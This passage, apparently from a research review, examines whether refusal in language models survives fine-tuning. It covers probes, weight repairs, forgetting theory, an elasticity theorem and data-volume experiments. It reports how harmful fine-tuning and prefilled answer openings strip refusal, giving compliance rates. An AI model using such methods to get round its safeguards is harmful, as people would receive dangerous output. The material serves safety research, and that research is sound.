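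Some base models can refuse selectively without further training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model by supplying the first few characters of its answer. When the answer began with an apology, the model refused harmful and harmless requests alike. When it began with a blank line and the word "Okay", the pattern of refusals moved closer to that of Olmo's assistant versions, and only 0.2 percent of unsafe requests got a harmful answer. When it began with "Okay" and a comma on the same line, 42.4 percent of unsafe requests got a harmful answer. If a blank line can make that much difference, ten training examples could plausibly turn a base model into one that refuses.

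However, Olmo 3 is an imperfect stand-in for a model that never had safety training, because the instruction examples in its midtraining data may have included refusals. Any recent base model's web data may also include refusals by other chatbots. This makes it harder to build the missing control and to say when a model first learned to refuse.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that the direction of internal activity associated with refusal already exists in base models, and that safety training makes use of it. Safety training may therefore only have to connect a model's existing recognition of harm to an existing way of declining. Later training might break that connection, and a few examples might make a new one.

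### Does recognition of harm survive?

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, looked for signs that three models still recognized harmful requests after losing their refusal. After training on 300 harmful examples, the models complied with 97 to 98 percent of harmful requests in one test. The researchers then trained a separate probe for each model, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the later layers, the probes scored above 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers point out that this does not prove the original safety mechanism was unchanged, because each probe could have relied on different signals.

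In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test. They trained a probe on each original model and applied it unchanged after harmful fine-tuning had removed refusal. Across six models, the probe scored between 0.75 and 0.995 on the same scale. But it ranked requests better than it classified them. In 49 of 72 cases, it classified no more than 60 percent of requests correctly, because fine-tuning had moved the scores of harmful and harmless requests past the old cutoff. Recalibrating the cutoff with harmless requests improved accuracy in many of those cases.

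So information about harm survived, but safety training may not have put it there. Using the same kind of test, Lee and colleagues found that three base models without safety training separated harmful from harmless requests almost as well (scoring 0.907 to 0.944) as the assistants built from them (0.946 to 0.976). Even a classifier based only on which words a request contained scored about 0.84. The fact that a model still recognizes harm is therefore weak evidence that refusal has survived, because much of that recognition was present before the model learned to refuse.

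Harmful fine-tuning may also leave a model able to start a refusal but not reliably finish it. Tian and colleagues measured how likely one model was to open its answer with a refusal after such fine-tuning. Of 32 harmful requests for which this probability was above 90 percent, 22 got an answer that began with a refusal and then supplied harmful content. This is another reason to judge complete answers when testing whether refusal has returned.

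### The best case for survival

The most striking recovery needed only one example. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, trained several assistants on 100 harmful examples, then gave them a single question about bypassing security checks, together with a short refusal. The models trained on it for ten passes. These are the shares of harmful requests they complied with:

| Model | Originally | After harmful training | After one refusal example |
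|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The models recovered from 1,000 harmful examples too. They also kept their scores on ordinary tasks such as writing database queries, so they hadn't learned to refuse everything. But those tasks include few innocent requests that sound dangerous, so the models may now follow a cruder rule than the original one, such as refusing anything that sounds dangerous.

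Each model returned roughly to its own starting level of safety, with Mistral the least safe both before and after, as we would expect if the example had uncovered an old rule. But the models also differ in their pretraining, which could affect how broadly they generalize from a new example. All three ended up slightly safer than they began, so the example must also have taught them something.

Zhang and colleagues explain the recovery with the gradient for a refusal example. Twenty directions accounted for 86 to 95 percent of its squared size, depending on the model. The gradient from a single general refusal would also change the model in nearly the same way as the gradient from a whole set of safety examples. This explains why one example can work about as well as many, but the same could be true of a model learning to refuse for the first time. Measuring these gradients in base models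 would show whether these patterns depend on earlier safety training.

Lee and colleagues avoided this problem with a repair that used no examples of refusal. They split the total change that harmful fine-tuning had made to the weights into directions, then removed the two largest from each changed part of the model. When the fine-tuning had been short, this restored refusal rates to between 76 and 100 percent in four models. Removing two random directions never raised them above 26 percent. Nothing in the procedure showed the models how to refuse, so whatever produced the refusals must already have been in the weights, which makes this the best evidence that the basis for refusal can remain after a model stops refusing.

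This evidence is still not conclusive. Removing the whole change would restore refusal in any model, because it would bring back the original weights. The two largest directions can make up much of that change, about 60 percent of its squared size in one set of Llama runs. The random directions were not matched to them in size, so the comparison may exaggerate how much the particular directions matter. The repair also worked less well after longer training. It restored 99 percent of a Llama model's original refusal rate after three passes through the harmful data, but only 35 percent after eight.

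Lee and colleagues also replaced the damaged model's internal activity at one layer with the original model's activity for the same request. Doing this at or beyond a certain depth restored refusal, whereas using activity from a harmless request did not. The later layers could evidently still turn the right internal state into a refusal. But that state came from the original model, so the result does not show that the damaged model could still produce it. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a repair that has the same limitation as evidence, because it copies the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights.

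Refusal can return even while the cause of its loss is still in place. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited models' weights to suppress refusal, then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instruction data, of which roughly 0.1 percent was explicit refusals. This restored much of the refusal without reversing the edits, apparently through a different mechanism. A model that starts refusing again may therefore be using the old mechanism, a new one, or both.

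Some of what supports refusal probably survives short periods of harmful training. The evidence comes mainly from Lee and colleagues' weight repair, not from the ten refusals. How much survives longer training is much less clear.

### How new facts can hide old ones

For facts, Palit and colleagues go further and explain how forgetting can hide something without erasing it. They use a small associative memory, a network that learns to return a particular value when given a particular key. In a biography, the key might be a person and the question about them, and the value the answer. The key for fact i is

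kᵢ = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · eᵢ

Here μ is a component that all the keys share, which might represent that the question is about a hometown. The component eᵢ is specific to one fact and might represent the person's name. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common.

The network multiplies the key by one set of weights to produce a hidden state, normalizes that state to a fixed length, and uses a second set of weights to give each possible answer a probability:

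p = softmax(W₂ · RMS(W₁k))

RMS is the normalization step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Palit and colleagues train this network on old facts A and B, then only on new facts, as in their biography experiment. The answers to A come from one half of the vocabulary, and the answers to B and the new facts come from the other half.

Each correction for a new fact also moves the hidden states of old facts, by an amount that depends on how similar their keys are. Two keys share mainly the component μ, so their similarity is close to α. Early in the new training, the hidden state h of an old fact therefore moves at approximately this rate:

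dh/dt = −α · δ̄

δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. It is the same for every old fact, so all their hidden states move in the same direction. Since every new answer lies in B's half of the vocabulary, they move toward that half. If the new answers come from both halves, the pushes largely cancel and there is no sudden collapse.

To see how this hides a fact, suppose that for one person in A, the right hometown, Boston, has a score of 6. Denver, another answer from A's half, has 3, and Lima, from B's half, has 2. If the shared shift adds 5 to every answer in B's half, Lima rises to 7 and the model gives the wrong answer. But Boston still beats Denver, so the model has kept the information that distinguishes this person from others in A. Subtracting the 5 points from B's half restores the right answer.

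Normalization can reverse the shift as training continues. Let s be the size of the shared shift and σ the size of the part of a hidden state that is specific to one new fact. Then

ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγₛₕ − sγᵢₙ𝒹) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

where d is the number of dimensions in the hidden state. The quantity γₛₕ measures how much the shared direction helps the model choose the right new answers, and γᵢₙ𝒹 measures how much the fact-specific parts help. Everything outside the first pair of brackets is positive, so the difference inside them determines whether the shift grows or shrinks.

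At first, the shared direction helps by steering the model toward the right half of the vocabulary, so γₛₕ is positive. The fact-specific parts point to wrong answers, so γᵢₙ𝒹 is negative. Both terms make the shift grow, and recall of A collapses. Once the model chooses from the right half, γₛₕ falls to about zero. As it learns the individual new facts, γᵢₙ𝒹 becomes positive, and the shift starts to shrink. Because normalization fixes the length of the hidden state, a large shared shift leaves little room for the details that identify each fact. Reducing the shift helps the model recall the new facts and, as a side effect, restores recall of the old ones. Without normalization, the collapse is permanent.

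Actual erasure happens more slowly. The fact-specific parts of the keys also overlap slightly, so each new fact shifts each old fact by a small amount that varies from one old fact to another. These shifts accumulate and disturb the differences between old facts. Removing a shared shift cannot repair that damage, so recovery is incomplete and a lasting decline follows.

Palit and colleagues confirmed the central prediction in a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, trained on invented biographies. For each attribute, they averaged the change in answer scores across the old facts. Subtracting this average removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. When they kept only the average, the collapse and recovery appeared without the slow decline.

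They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, on facts it could already recall. They fine-tuned it either on invented people with randomly assigned details or on real products and their manufacturers. Recall of the old facts fell in both cases but recovered only with the invented people. Their explanation is that a product gives a clue to its manufacturer, since a car probably comes from a carmaker. The shared direction therefore keeps helping the model answer, so training never reverses the shift.

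Removing the largest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts even in the product run, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The decline had looked like permanent erasure but was mostly a lasting shift. But Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model, and the invented people and real products differ in other ways that might explain the difference in recovery. They also call their small memory network deliberately extreme and expect weaker recovery on real data.

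### A hypothesis about refusal

Palit and colleagues studied only facts, so any application to refusal is a hypothesis. Examples of obedient answers may all push a model in the same direction, toward a willing reply. This shift would affect responses to harmful requests as well as harmless ones, and could hide refusal within a few training steps. If so, removing the largest directions of the weight change should restore refusal after short training, but work less well once slower, more specific changes have built up.

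Lee and colleagues' results fit both predictions, but the researchers did not measure whether the model's internal states for harmful requests had moved together. Longer training may also have spread the shift over more directions without erasing anything. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw harmful replies rise and then fall, which resembles a collapse and recovery, but they did not look for a shared shift either, and faulty ratings may explain part of the pattern.

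The hypothesis also implies that refusal may not return on its own. If a willing opening helps with every example in the new data, training creates no pressure to reverse the shift, just as it created none with the real products. Refusal could then stay hidden for as long as that training continues.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that harmful requests all call for the same response. Old facts can be recovered after the shared shift because each keeps its own answer. If refusal depends on a single direction that harmful requests share, such a shift may alter the refusal rule itself and leave only the model's ability to tell which requests are harmful, much of which base models already have.

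An experiment could test whether refusal was erased or hidden by subtracting the average change in the model's internal activity, measured across many harmful and harmless requests, and checking which requests the model then refuses. If it refuses mainly the harmful ones, that would suggest the old rule was still there. The same subtraction should not produce comparable refusals in a copy that never had safety training.

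## Does more training protect a disposition as it protects a fact?

According to the volume argument, a model keeps what it trained on at length and soon loses what it trained on briefly. If so, developers could make refusal last by training a model on more safety examples. The argument relies on an analogy with facts, but recent experiments provide weaker evidence than one might expect that more training protects even facts.

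### How practice affects facts

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a small Qwen model twenty invented facts one after another, such as that zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. One copy of the model trained repeatedly on the same statement of each fact, while another trained on 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences. After the twentieth fact, the first answered 1 percent of questions about the earlier facts correctly, and the second answered 46 percent. On a second set of facts, they scored 3 and 37 percent.

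It would be natural to conclude that variety makes a fact durable, but a further experiment points to a different explanation. The researchers taught the model one fact, followed by ten others, and varied the method for the first fact and the later ones separately. These are the shares of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly:

| How the model learned the first fact | Later facts taught by repetition | Later facts taught with variety |
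|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Variety | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The way the model learned the first fact made no clear difference. Variety helped by making the later training less destructive. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because training on a repeated sentence changed the weights more. They also found that repeating a single fact eight times as much did not consistently improve the model's answers to questions that required using the fact, but they tested this immediately after training, not after the model had been trained on later facts.

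The timing of training can affect how well a model retains what it learns, even when the amount of training stays the same. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on web text, then trained them on text about music and finally on text about chemistry. Every model saw each music passage once, but some saw a portion of the passages during pretraining. Those models were worse at predicting music text just before the chemistry training and better at it afterwards. In another experiment, all the models trained on music until they stopped improving and performed about equally well, but the ones with early exposure kept more of what they had learned. The researchers found a similar benefit for instruction data, which is closer to training a disposition, but did not test refusals.

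More pretraining can even make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues report in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that, after instruction tuning, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2 percent worse on several standard tests than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

### Elasticity and data compression

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known formal version of the volume argument. It claims that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to their pretraining behavior. The theory starts from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are equivalent. A token the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three.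 Training lets the data be stored in fewer bits. The compression rate, γ, is the compressed length of a dataset divided by its original length.

A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly. Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a branching tree of possible token sequences and cut the tree off at a depth that depends on the size of the model. They assume the model compresses what remains as well as possible. If it trains on several datasets, the probability of each branch is an average weighted by their sizes:

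p = Σ|Dᵢ|pᵢ / Σ|Dᵢ|

The theorem concerns a large dataset D₁, such as pretraining text, a small one D₂, such as alignment data, and an even smaller amount of new data D₃. Let k = |D₁|/|D₂|, which is large, and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, which is small. Then

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where γ₁ and γ₂ are compression rates adjusted so that they are comparable across datasets, and Θ means "in proportion to, apart from a constant". As new data arrives, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

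Suppose that D₁ is 1,000 times as large as D₂ and the constant is 1. If new data raised the loss on pretraining text by 0.001 bits per token, which is barely noticeable, it would raise the loss on alignment data by 1 bit per token. This would halve the typical probability of each token in a safe reply.

The value of k in practice depends on what one counts. In tokens, it is about 130 for all of Olmo 3 7B's post-training and in the thousands for the safety data alone. In computing power, it would be below 3 at the best split for the larger of the small reasoning models described earlier, although the theorem assumes that k is large. The low value doesn't help refusal much, because that computing power went into reasoning. Under the theorem, a long stage of mathematical training is more data that competes with the safety examples.

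### What the theorem leaves out

As a smaller example of the same weighted average, suppose the pretraining data contains 1,000 replies to harmful requests, 100 of which are refusals, and the safety data contains 10 replies, all refusals. A model that fits everything as a single dataset will refuse with probability 110/1,010, or 10.9 percent. Adding one reply that complies lowers this to 110/1,011. The loss on each reply in the safety data then rises by about 0.0014 bits, while the average loss on the pretraining data falls by about 0.000014 bits. The first change is 100 times as large as the second, which matches the ratio of the pretraining data's size to the safety data's.

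But the changes have opposite signs, as they would with other numbers. When a model fits the combined data as well as possible, any small change that improves its fit to one dataset worsens its fit to the other. Which fit improves depends on the content of the new data, while the dataset sizes determine how far each fit moves. If the new reply had been a refusal, the fit to the safety data would have improved. The theorem has both rates moving in the same direction because its proof drops the small dataset from the mixture at a step where the larger terms cancel and the small dataset determines the sign.

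The other problem is the 10.9 percent figure, because a model like this would never refuse reliably, whereas real assistants refuse most plainly harmful requests after safety training. This is because safety training comes late, and recent training has a disproportionate effect on behavior. The theorem treats all the data as one shuffled collection, so order makes no difference. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, changing the order of the same data changed the outcome.

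Comparing amounts of data also ignores whether the data teaches many things or one. Only a minute fraction of a pretraining corpus mentions the boiling point of ammonia, so the size of the corpus is a poor measure of how much training that fact received. Safety examples largely teach the same rule, and a model may well have been trained on more examples of refusal than of most facts it can recall. But once the model has learned the rule, it makes little error on additional examples, which leaves training little to correct. A few hundred examples were enough for the Llama model described earlier, and tens of thousands more might do little to strengthen the rule.

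Ji and colleagues give a different main limitation of their theory, which is the assumption that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed pattern, a Pareto distribution. They call for studies of whether real data fits this pattern.

### Resistance and rebound

The experiments could support elasticity even if the theorem fails. Ji and colleagues tested two claims. The first, which they call resistance, is that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behavior. They fine-tuned three Llama models on general instructions, truthful answers or safe replies, and saved each model after every third of the data. Then they trained earlier versions on replies from later ones, and vice versa.

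Training a later version back toward an earlier one produced a lower training error than training in the other direction in all 27 comparisons. Some differences were substantial, such as 0.228 against 0.271 for Llama 3 8B with safety data, between the first and last versions. Others were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 for Llama 2 13B, between the last two versions. The two directions also use different replies as targets, which weakens the comparison. If the earlier version wrote more predictable replies, any model might learn them with less error, whatever its history. Training an unrelated model on both sets of replies would test this.

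The second claim, rebound, is that a model returns to its earlier behavior faster the further alignment has moved it. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe replies, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples scored better at first, but after a small amount of opposite training their scores had fallen faster and were worse than those of the other models. The decline then leveled off. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in versions of the small model TinyLlama that had more pretraining.

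This is awkward for the idea that volume gives durability. By the inverse-size rule, ten times as much alignment data should mean a tenth of the change. The experiments found faster change. Ji and colleagues explain that a model with more alignment training is further from its pretraining behavior, so the pull is stronger. Their spring formula allows for this, because the force depends on distance as well as size:

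force ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔD_KL

Here ΔD_KL is the change in the gap between the model's outputs and the dataset. Extra safety training increases both size and distance, so unless the theory specifies how much each one grows, it is consistent with either slower or faster decline.

The experiments also don't establish that the models were returning to their pretrained behavior. Unsafe examples teach unsafe behavior directly, so a model that becomes less safe may just be learning the new data. When the researchers reversed the order of the film reviews, training on negative ones first and positive ones second, they saw the same pattern. A model trained on 10,000 positive reviews has also learned how to write reviews, and may need to change only the tone. Something similar could happen with safe replies. To separate rebound from ordinary learning, researchers would need to train the models on new data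 that favors neither behavior and check whether they move toward their pretrained versions.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) came closer to that test in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* by using ordinary instruction data. They ranked 15,000 examples by the size of the gradient each produced in an assistant, then trained copies of the assistant on different sets of 3,000. Harmful requests to a Qwen model succeeded 2.1 percent of the time before this training, 18.4 percent after training on the examples with the largest gradients, and 5.8 percent after training on examples near the median. The copy trained on the largest gradients was also closer to the pretrained model than the median copy was, with a divergence of 0.14 compared with 0.18, and further from the original assistant.

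This fits the idea of a pull toward pretraining, though the researchers call their support for it preliminary. But they did not vary the amount of safety training, and they trained every copy on the same number of new examples, so the results don't specifically support the volume argument. The examples with large gradients were mostly tasks with very short answers, which clash with an assistant's wordy style. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models that learn to answer this briefly can produce fragments that a safety judge mislabels as harmful, so some of the difference might come from the scoring.

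Another proposal, *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026), explains reversion by a model's history rather than the amount of data. It argues that early training establishes a persistent direction in the weights and that the model tends to drift back along it during later fine-tuning.

### More safety examples

Varying the number of safety examples is a more direct way to test the volume argument. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* describes an experiment that turned a Llama 2 7B base model into an assistant with different amounts of safety data, then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions or dialogue summaries. These are the percentages of replies to harmful requests that a classifier marked as unsafe:

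| Safety examples | Before further training | After instructions | After summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000 | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 5,000 | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| About 7,700 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

The models with more safety examples ended up safer, but they also started safer and lost nearly as much safety as the others. Training on instructions added about 35 percentage points of unsafe replies to the models with 1,000 and 5,000 examples, and 29 points to the model with 7,700. Training on summaries added 27, 30 and 26 points, respectively. The extra safety data therefore mainly gave the models a safer starting point, and there is only slight evidence that it reduced the decline.

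In the same paper, training on 100 deliberately harmful examples raised the unsafe share by 55 points in the model with 1,000 safety examples and by about 60 points in the other two. Those two models lost more safety, as Ji and colleagues would predict, but they still ended up safer than the first, which contradicts the stronger result that more safety training leaves a model worse off.

With the larger Llama 2 13B, more safety data helped less consistently. After training on harmless instructions, the model with the full safety set gave unsafe replies 38 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the model with 5,000 safety examples, 59 percent with 1,000, and 50 percent with none. The harmless instructions apparently made the model with no safety data safer, since 71 percent of its replies had been unsafe before. Further training can therefore move a model toward the level of safety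 in the new data, rather than only eroding the safety it already had.

### What the model learns to say

The wording of refusals in training may matter more than their number. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that assistants lose refusal easily because they learn it as a stock phrase. (A different group restored refusal with a single example.) When the researchers sent Llama 3 8B 1,000 harmful instructions, half its replies began with "I cannot provide information". Its replies to ordinary instructions varied far more.

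They then trained models to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed, fluent sentence unrelated to the request. The models learned either reply almost perfectly within about 100 steps, on new requests as well as the training ones. This suggests that learning a stock refusal can be much like learning any other constant reply, with little connection to the request's content.

Zhang and colleagues compared how strongly training on different replies would change a model by calculating gradients for the same four harmful requests with four kinds of target reply. The similarity score is 1 if a gradient points in the same direction as the gradient for a fixed refusal, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

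| Target reply | Error | Gradient size | Similarity to fixed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed text | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Reply written for the request | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

The model is already fairly likely to give a reply that fits the request, so training it to do so takes only a small push, while a stock refusal is unlikely and takes a large one. Zhang and colleagues infer that later training can easily overwrite the refusal because it is so far from the model's usual language. The gradients are consistent with this but do not establish it, since a response that takes a large push to learn is not necessarily easy to undo. The gradients also come from one batch and only the output layer, and the replies differ in length.

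The retention experiment is more informative. Zhang and colleagues trained three base models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, with different replies to the harmful ones. The first group of models learned fixed refusals, the second learned replies from an existing assistant, and the third learned explanations of why the particular request was harmful. All of them then trained on 10,000 harmless instructions. The table gives the share of replies to harmful requests that a judge rated harmful, before and after this last stage:

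| Model | Fixed refusals | Assistant's replies | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

The number of safety examples is the same in every column, so volume cannot explain the differences. Models trained on explanations were the safest at both stages in all three families. It is less clear whether explanations made safety more durable, since those models also started safer. In Llama, the harmful share rose by 26 points with explanations and 38 with fixed refusals. The rises were nearly equal in Mistral, at 60 and 63 points, while in Qwen the share rose more with explanations, by 30 points compared with 26. In both Qwen and Mistral, the rise was smallest with the assistant's own replies, many of which were fairly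 formulaic.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test in which the models began at more similar levels of safety. They took several safe replies to each request and used DPO to train one copy of a model to prefer the reply that was most predictable to the original model, and another copy to prefer the least predictable. The harmful share rose from 14.8 to 58.6 percent in the first copy and from 12.9 to 65.8 percent in the second, so the first copy began slightly less safe but ended up safer. This is better evidence that the form of a reply affects how long safety lasts, though predictable replies may also differ in length and variety.

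The advantage of learning explanations extended to a different kind of later training. After training on school math problems, Llama's refusal rate fell from 60.6 to 16.2 percent if it had learned fixed refusals and from 67.7 to 34.2 percent if it had learned explanations. Both versions wrongly refused 9 to 10 percent of innocent requests that sounded dangerous, so the version that learned explanations was not safer merely because it refused more of everything. Still, even that version lost about half its refusals.

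Variety in the later training helped O'Neill and colleagues' model retain facts. Zhang and colleagues varied the safety training and kept the later data fixed. An experiment on refusal that varied both, as O'Neill and colleagues did for facts, would show whether refusal follows the same rule as facts or benefits from how the model first learned it.

### Concentrated training and steep losses

Zhang and colleagues also kept the number of safety examples at 1,000 while reducing the number of harmless ones, so that safety examples rose from 10 to 80 percent of the mix. The models became safer and their safety survived further training better, but they became less useful. This suggests that the share of safety data matters independently of its volume.

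*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* seems to point the other way. It reports experiments on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with fine-tuning data that contained different amounts of ordinary pretraining text. The researchers then trained the model on pretraining text alone and examined how each step damaged what fine-tuning had taught. For a small change Δ in the weights, the change in error on the fine-tuning data is approximately

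g·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

where g is the gradient and H describes how quickly the slope changes. The first term is positive when the old and new data want the weights to move in opposite directions. The second measures curvature. If the model sits at the bottom of a valley, g is zero and only the second term matters. In a narrow valley, a small step in any direction raises the error sharply.

The curvature term mattered more as the fine-tuning data contained less pretraining text. The valley was especially steep in the direction the later training took. Curvature can therefore erase a fine-tuned behavior even when the old and new data do not directly conflict.

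This also describes real safety training better than the elasticity theorem does. A model that has just finished safety training probably fits the safety data closely and so is near the bottom of a valley in the loss. The steepness of that valley determines how much a small step raises the loss, and adding more examples of the same kind does not necessarily widen the valley.

The two findings about concentration can both be right, because the researchers diluted the data with different material and used different later training. Pretraining text may widen the valley, while thousands of compliant replies to harmless instructions may weaken the tendency to refuse. Nobody has tested both kinds of dilution on refusal in the same model, and a model with 70 million parameters is tiny even for this research.

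Curvature affects knowledge as well. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on mixtures of mathematics and general text. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the error on general text was about ten times as sensitive to updates as the error on other tasks. Training on a narrow mixture can therefore endanger a model's broad knowledge, even after pretraining on trillions of tokens.

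### Similarity between old and new data

The experiment that varied the amount of safety data also varied the data's content. The researchers chose sets of 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples whose internal representations were either similar to or different from those of the later training data. They expected the similar sets to produce more fragile guardrails.

In most of the comparisons with harmless later data, models became less safe when their safety examples resembled that data. Researchers trained a Llama 2 7B model on 5,000 safety examples and then on dialogue summaries. Afterward, 39.0 percent of its replies were unsafe if the safety examples had resembled the summaries, compared with 35.7 percent if they had not. The largest difference was 10.3 percentage points, in the 13B model. But similarity usually mattered less than the number of safety examples, and the pattern did not always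 hold. With 1,000 safety examples and later training on instructions, the 7B model was least safe when the researchers had chosen the safety examples at random.

This seems to contradict French's explanation that networks can keep what they learned in a regular domain because new items resemble old ones. The difference may be whether similar inputs call for similar responses. If they do, training on one can reinforce the other. But if a harmless request resembles a harmful one and calls for an answer instead of a refusal, training on it also makes the model more likely to answer the harmful one. Facts can interfere with each other in this way too. O'Neill and colleagues found that when their model could no longer recall a fact, 69 percent of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. Refusal may still be especially exposed, because most later training consists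 of answering questions.

### The objective of the later training

The training objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve, is another possible influence. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on the same tasks with six objectives, then measured how often prompts designed to get around refusal succeeded. The objectives gave similar results after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training but diverged at 200,000 or more. After 800,000 tokens of math training, the prompts succeeded 8.7 percent of the time on a Llama model trained with ORPO, an objective that combines imitation with a preference for better replies over worse ones, and the model's math accuracy was 60.0 percent. With a method that sometimes explicitly asks for bad behavior during training, so that the model associates the behavior with being asked, the prompts succeeded 9.3 percent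 of the time and math accuracy was 73.5 percent.

This experiment varied the later training, not the safety training, so it addresses what causes damage rather than how strongly the model had learned. It also did not fully isolate the effect of the objective, because the preference methods used unsafe replies as examples of what to avoid, which gave them safety information that plain imitation lacked. The averages are less clear than the results at large training budgets. Averaged across all amounts of math training, plain imitation had a success rate of 8.5 percent, lower than every alternative except ORPO. On the other three tasks, the differences between methods were within the margins of error.

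Thede and colleagues found that DPO caused much less decline than imitation across knowledge and behavior. This is stronger evidence that the training objective matters, and it suggests that a good objective protects both.

### Learning a goal along with abilities

Some AI safety researchers suspect that the volume argument is based on the wrong quantity. They hypothesize that a model's values will come mostly from whichever part of training gave it its abilities. A model that learned to plan and carry out long tasks under feedback that also rewarded honesty might use those skills honestly. If it learned the skills first and honesty separately, its honesty might remain confined to situations like those in the honesty training. Supporters compare the first case to raising a child in a moral tradition, and the second to making a pupil copy out a promise or attend one ethics class.

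Unlike elasticity, the hypothesis predicts that doubling the number of separate refusal examples would do little, but that placing the same examples within the training that builds abilities could do a lot. If the hypothesis is right, the growing share of reinforcement learning in training would also matter for safety, even if none of it is labeled safety training.

One objection is that coding exercises seldom give a model any reason to care about human control, because it is not at stake in them. Perfect feedback on code could therefore produce a model that codes well but has no particular attitude to oversight. Another is that a thorough upbringing also resembles the situations a person will face later more closely than an ethics class does, so the resemblance between training and use may be what matters. A third is that narrow fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's behavior far outside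 the subject it covers, which is hard to explain if separate lessons always stay separate.

A disposition that shares more of its internal mechanisms with useful skills, as refusal seems to with mathematics in *When Thinking Backfires*, might be harder to remove without damaging those skills. But it might also be more likely to change whenever a developer trains those skills further.

The argument rests largely on analogy, and the experiments above do not test it. An experiment that did would use the same safety examples in three groups of models. The first group would be trained on them in a separate stage, and the second alongside tasks that teach a new skill. The third would be trained on them at the same point as the second, but next to unrelated text, to rule out a simple effect of timing. All three groups would then go through the same harmless fine-tuning. If the second group kept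 the disposition longer, and the other two lost it at the same rate, the likely reason would be that the second group learned it together with the skill.

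## Does a disposition last longer if it is taught during pretraining?

If safety training is fragile partly because it comes last, developers could teach safe behavior earlier, while a model is still learning language and facts. The best evidence that choices made in pretraining can last comes from a study of knowledge. Researchers kept certain biology out of a model's pretraining data and found it hard to teach the model that biology later. The same researchers doubt that filtering the data works for dispositions. Others have since tried to shape dispositions during pretraining, with mixed results.

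### Facts a model never learned

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, some of them without text about the biology of dangerous pathogens. They compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 biology documents. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, or 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 percent of the midtraining documents. A weaker filter added a classifier that let harmless documents back into midtraining.

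The researchers then gave the models a four-option test on this biology, leaving out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model got 43.6 percent right and the model with the weaker filter got 33.9 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent. The two models were almost equal in general knowledge and common sense. To check that the filtered model was not just bad at multiple-choice tests, the researchers trained both models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents about other subjects. Each gained only about 2 points on the biology test, so the gap was due to a difference in knowledge.

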